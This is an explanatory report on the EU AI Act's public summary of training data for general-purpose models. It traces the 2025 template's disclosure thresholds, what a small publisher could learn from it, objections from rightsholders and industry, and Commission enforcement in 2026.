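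France treated the promise as important. When the Council formally adopted the Act in May 2024, France repeated its support for the Commission's declaration, and specifically for a template and guidelines on the summary, in a statement published by the Council of the European Union. That year a Commission official also repeated the formula about balance almost word for word to Reuters, in a story republished as XM's *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency*. In the same story, Parliament's negotiator Dragoș Tudorache said the datasets should be public and detailed enough for Scarlett Johansson or Beyoncé to find out whether a company had used their work. By December 2024, a task force set up by the French culture ministry had drafted its own summary template, published by CSPLA (2024), the ministry's advisory council on literary and artistic property.

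## What must developers disclose under the template, and who objected?

The AI Office showed its own draft of the template to AI companies, rightsholders and others on Friday 17 January 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on it early the following Monday in *AI model providers, right holders see approach to EU training data template*. The part of his article outside MLex's paywall describes a form in three sections: general information such as the types of content, a list of data sources "from datasets to the open Internet", and practices such as respecting opt-outs. The European AI Office's slides from the meeting, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), have the same three sections.

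Under the draft, a company would name only the data sets that made up more than 5% of their category and the top 10% of the internet domains it had scraped. The form's usefulness depended on these thresholds, but Bertuzzi's free summary leaves them out. A publisher without an MLex subscription could learn from him that a list of sources was coming, but not how much companies could leave off it. Members of the working group had two weeks to comment on the draft, in no more than 500 words.

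### What counts as an ingredient?

The AI Office promised on its slides to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe", a comparison COMMUNIA had used against France a year earlier. The French culture ministry's task force used it too, but wanted much more detail than the AI Office did. In *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024) wanted companies to publish "the precise list of ingredients".

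The task force wanted companies to list the address of each web page they had collected and the date they copied it, except for public-domain and openly licensed material, which they could describe in general terms. Companies would also have to disclose whether they had licensing deals, but not with whom. Their methods of filtering the data and breaking it into units for training would stay secret. The task force did not consider the length of the list an obstacle, arguing that a company that can build a model with billions of parameters can also list billions of addresses.

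This list would include pages that the company filtered out before training. The task force accepted this because the company could then prove that it had removed them. At present the burden falls on rightsholders. The task force had seen evidence that when they ask whether a company used their work, the company tells them to name the work and the place it supposedly came from. In January 2024, the French government had tried to keep the summary from the public. By the end of the year, the task force, which was set up to support France's position in the negotiations, was recommending one of the most demanding versions of it.

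Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation designed their form for a wider group of readers, including privacy advocates and researchers who study discrimination. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) therefore also calls for information on how companies filter, anonymise and process their data. The French task force would have let companies keep much of this secret as part of the recipe for their models.

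Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, supported that design. Its paper *EU Training Data Transparency* suggested that companies list the largest web domains in their data, and gave figures for FineWeb, a public data set with text from 4 million domains. The 1,000 largest domains supply 13% of FineWeb's pages, and the 10,000 largest supply 28%. Such a list is short enough to be practical and gives a fair idea of what kind of text a company used. It is much less helpful to the owner of a small website, as later became clear with the AI Office's similar approach.

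### The template of 24 July 2025

The European Commission issued the final template in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), nine days before the duty to publish summaries took effect. How much a company must disclose depends on where it got the data.

| Source | Draft of 17 January 2025 | Template of 24 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public data sets | Names and links for those above 5% of the category | Names and links for those above 3% of the public data of the same type, such as text or images; a general description of the rest |
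| Data licensed from rightsholders | Total size for each type of content | Whether the company has such licences, and for which types of content |
| Other private data sets | Names of those above 5% of the category | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites the company scraped | Top 10% of domains for each type of content | Top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped, representing all types |
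| Websites scraped by a small or medium-sized company | Top 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, unless the model poses systemic risk | Top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower |
| Users' data | Total size and a list of the services it came from | Whether the company used it, and a general description of the services |
| Data generated by AI | Total size and the name of the model | Names of the models used if they are on the market; information about any others |

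Most of the changes between January and July allow more secrecy. Companies no longer have to give the size of each source, only a total for each type of content, and they can give that total as one of three ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a 10,000-fold difference. The lower threshold for public data sets, however, requires more disclosure. Companies must also apply it separately to each type of content, so they must disclose a large music collection even if they used far more text.

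The Commission itself decided how to balance transparency against trade secrets for each type of data source, and the template doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of data. The Commission said licensed data needs little disclosure because the rightsholders are parties to the deals. But a publisher deciding whether to offer its archive to a company can't learn from the template who else has done so. The rule on other private data sets also favours companies that buy from obscure suppliers, since they only have to name a data set if it is already publicly known.

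The form covers every stage of training, but not material that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. In *Like Company*, Szpunar was willing to presume that a chatbot had used news articles in this second way, and the form would not show that use. Companies must describe how they respected opt-outs before and during data collection. The January draft also required them to describe how they removed opted-out works afterwards, but the form no longer includes that requirement. This later step could remove, for example, a copy of a novel that had arrived in someone else's data set without its opt-out notice.

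### What a small publisher can find out

Suppose the novelist's publisher is a small firm with its own website, and a large AI company has scraped 4 million domains, the number in FineWeb. The company must list 400,000 of them, and the publisher searches the list and finds its own domain.

The publisher now knows that the company scraped its site and used some of the content for training. The summary names the company's crawler and gives the months it collected data, so the publisher can look for the crawler in its server records and check whether it visited after the publisher had opted out. That would be useful evidence, and far more than the publisher could have obtained from the chatbot. But the summary does not identify which pages were used. If the site carries a sample chapter as well as publicity material and an events calendar, the company may have used only the calendar.

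A publisher that doesn't find its domain in the list can't tell whether the company never visited the site or left it out as one of the 3.6 million domains it did not have to list. A start-up that had scraped the same 4 million domains would have to list only 1,000. If its data resembled FineWeb, the unlisted domains would account for about 87% of the pages. A publisher with a page on a shared blogging service may find the service in the list but not its own page, because the form requires only names in the style of "example.com".

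The novel may also have reached the company in a public data set of books. If the company used 10 trillion tokens from public text data sets, it has to name only those with more than 300 billion. A collection of 200,000 novels, at 100,000 tokens each, comes to 20 billion, so the company could use all of them and include the collection in a general description of its smaller data sets. If it had downloaded a snapshot of Common Crawl instead of scraping the web itself, it would have to name the snapshot but would not have to list its domains.

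Rightsholders can still ask a company whether it scraped and used their protected content from domains missing from the list, and the Commission recommends that companies answer. This resembles the French proposal of January 2024, except that no third party passes on the request and the company can refuse to answer. If it refuses, the rightsholder could try mediation or go to court. The AI Office checks only that the company filled in the form correctly.

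### Who objected?

A coalition of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected the template on 30 July, together with the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines. In News Media Europe's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), they called the outcome "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives" and complained that the Commission had largely ignored them. They said the template would not provide sufficient transparency about most of the protected works used in training. The publisher's case supports them, because a company can fill in every field honestly without naming a single book. However, the Act requires a summary, and the work-by-work disclosure that rightsholders had wanted in the consultation would have been hard to call a summary.

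AI companies had objected during the consultation that too much detail could create security weaknesses and help competitors. According to the AI Office's slides, they opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses, the precise composition of the data and specific ways of processing it. The template largely follows their position on these points, though the list of domains was a compromise. Open Future quotes the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, as saying that trade secrets "need to be safeguarded at all costs".

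Open Future replied that EU law limits the protection of trade secrets. Information qualifies only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even then, a law can require disclosure in the public interest. Open Future also argued that data sets anyone can download are hardly secret. That is true of each data set, but the legal definition, which the French task force quotes, also covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of information. A company's selection of sources could therefore be a trade secret even if every source is public. The task force's plan partly avoids this problem, because a list of pages made before filtering does not show which ones the company kept.

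Cost is a weaker objection to this form, particularly for start-ups, which can stop listing domains at 1,000. It is a more serious objection to opt-out requirements. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on CCIA's blog, Wham (2026) warned that the Commission could make AI innovation much more expensive by requiring companies to follow opt-out methods that don't work well. Those costs would come from the copyright policy, which the code of practice covers, and companies would face them even if they didn't have to publish a summary.

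### A code "further diluted"

Outside experts drafted the code of practice while the AI Office was working on the template. On 11 March 2025, the day the third draft came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI copyright measures further diluted in EU code of practice* that the draft made the commitments proportionate to the provider's size, dropped the requirement to verify that third-party data sets complied with copyright law, and limited the ability to lodge complaints. From a rightsholder's point of view, "diluted" is a fair description. The loss of the verification requirement matters most to the novelist, whose book may be in a third-party data set.

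Rightsholders agreed with the description, and a coalition of them wrote that "no code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft" (Meyer, 2025, *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*, Fortune). They objected that the only opt-out method the draft treated as binding was robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid and that crawlers often ignore. They also complained that companies would no longer have to be open about how they complied with opt-outs. The draft required only "reasonable efforts" not to crawl piracy sites.

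Bruegel thought the same draft was still too restrictive. Its *A planned code of practice* (2025) focuses more on the opt-out itself than on the draft's changes. According to the paper, opt-outs cover 25–30% of online content, and the share is rising. It argues that developers cannot negotiate licences with millions of owners, so models will get worse and start-ups will suffer most. It also argues that training alone does not harm rightsholders' economic interests, which the rightsholders dispute. Like the rightsholders, Bruegel found the draft more lenient on data collected by third parties. But a voluntary code could not have satisfied Bruegel, because it wants to change the copyright law behind the opt-out.

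### Models trained outside the EU

It is doubtful whether the copyright policy can protect works that a company copies outside the EU, for example in California. Bertuzzi's colleague Inbar Preiss covered this question for MLex in *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), reporting an analysis by Quintais for the Lisbon Council, a think tank whose research had support from Meta and Google. Copyright law applies where the copying happens, so Quintais concluded that a company training abroad would not have to respect EU opt-outs at that stage, despite the recital intended to make it do so. He suggested that legislators could delete the recital, and noted that the drafters of the code had already removed their references to it. Szpunar discusses training abroad in his opinion of November 2026, but he considers the questions in that part hypothetical, so the court may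 not rule on it in *Like Company*. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI and copyright are pending, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company*. The duty to publish a summary is less doubtful, because it applies to any general-purpose model on the EU market and does not depend on whether the training infringed copyright.

### Enforcement in 2026

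On 10 March 2026 Parliament voted for new rules on AI and copyright (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). It called for itemised lists of the works used in training, although its negotiators had accepted a summary without them in December 2023. Such lists would bring back the difficulty of working out which material is protected by copyright. The vote did not change the template.

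The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the AI Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool.

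Bertuzzi had left MLex by then, and Maximilian Henning broke the news of the requests at Euractiv. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. Euractiv added that many developers had so far given little or no information about their training data.

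A year after the duty took effect, the Commission was therefore still trying to get some companies to publish a summary or even reply. A company that ignores a formal request can expect another, and then a fine if it still does not answer. A separate question is whether a thin but complete summary is good enough. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such disclosures will not make companies accountable while the practices and reasoning behind their data sets stay hidden. Those details matter more to researchers than to the novelist's publisher, which mainly wants to know whether the book was in the training data.

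Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so a missing summary for one of these models is not yet a breach. They may leave out information that no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided they state and justify what is missing.
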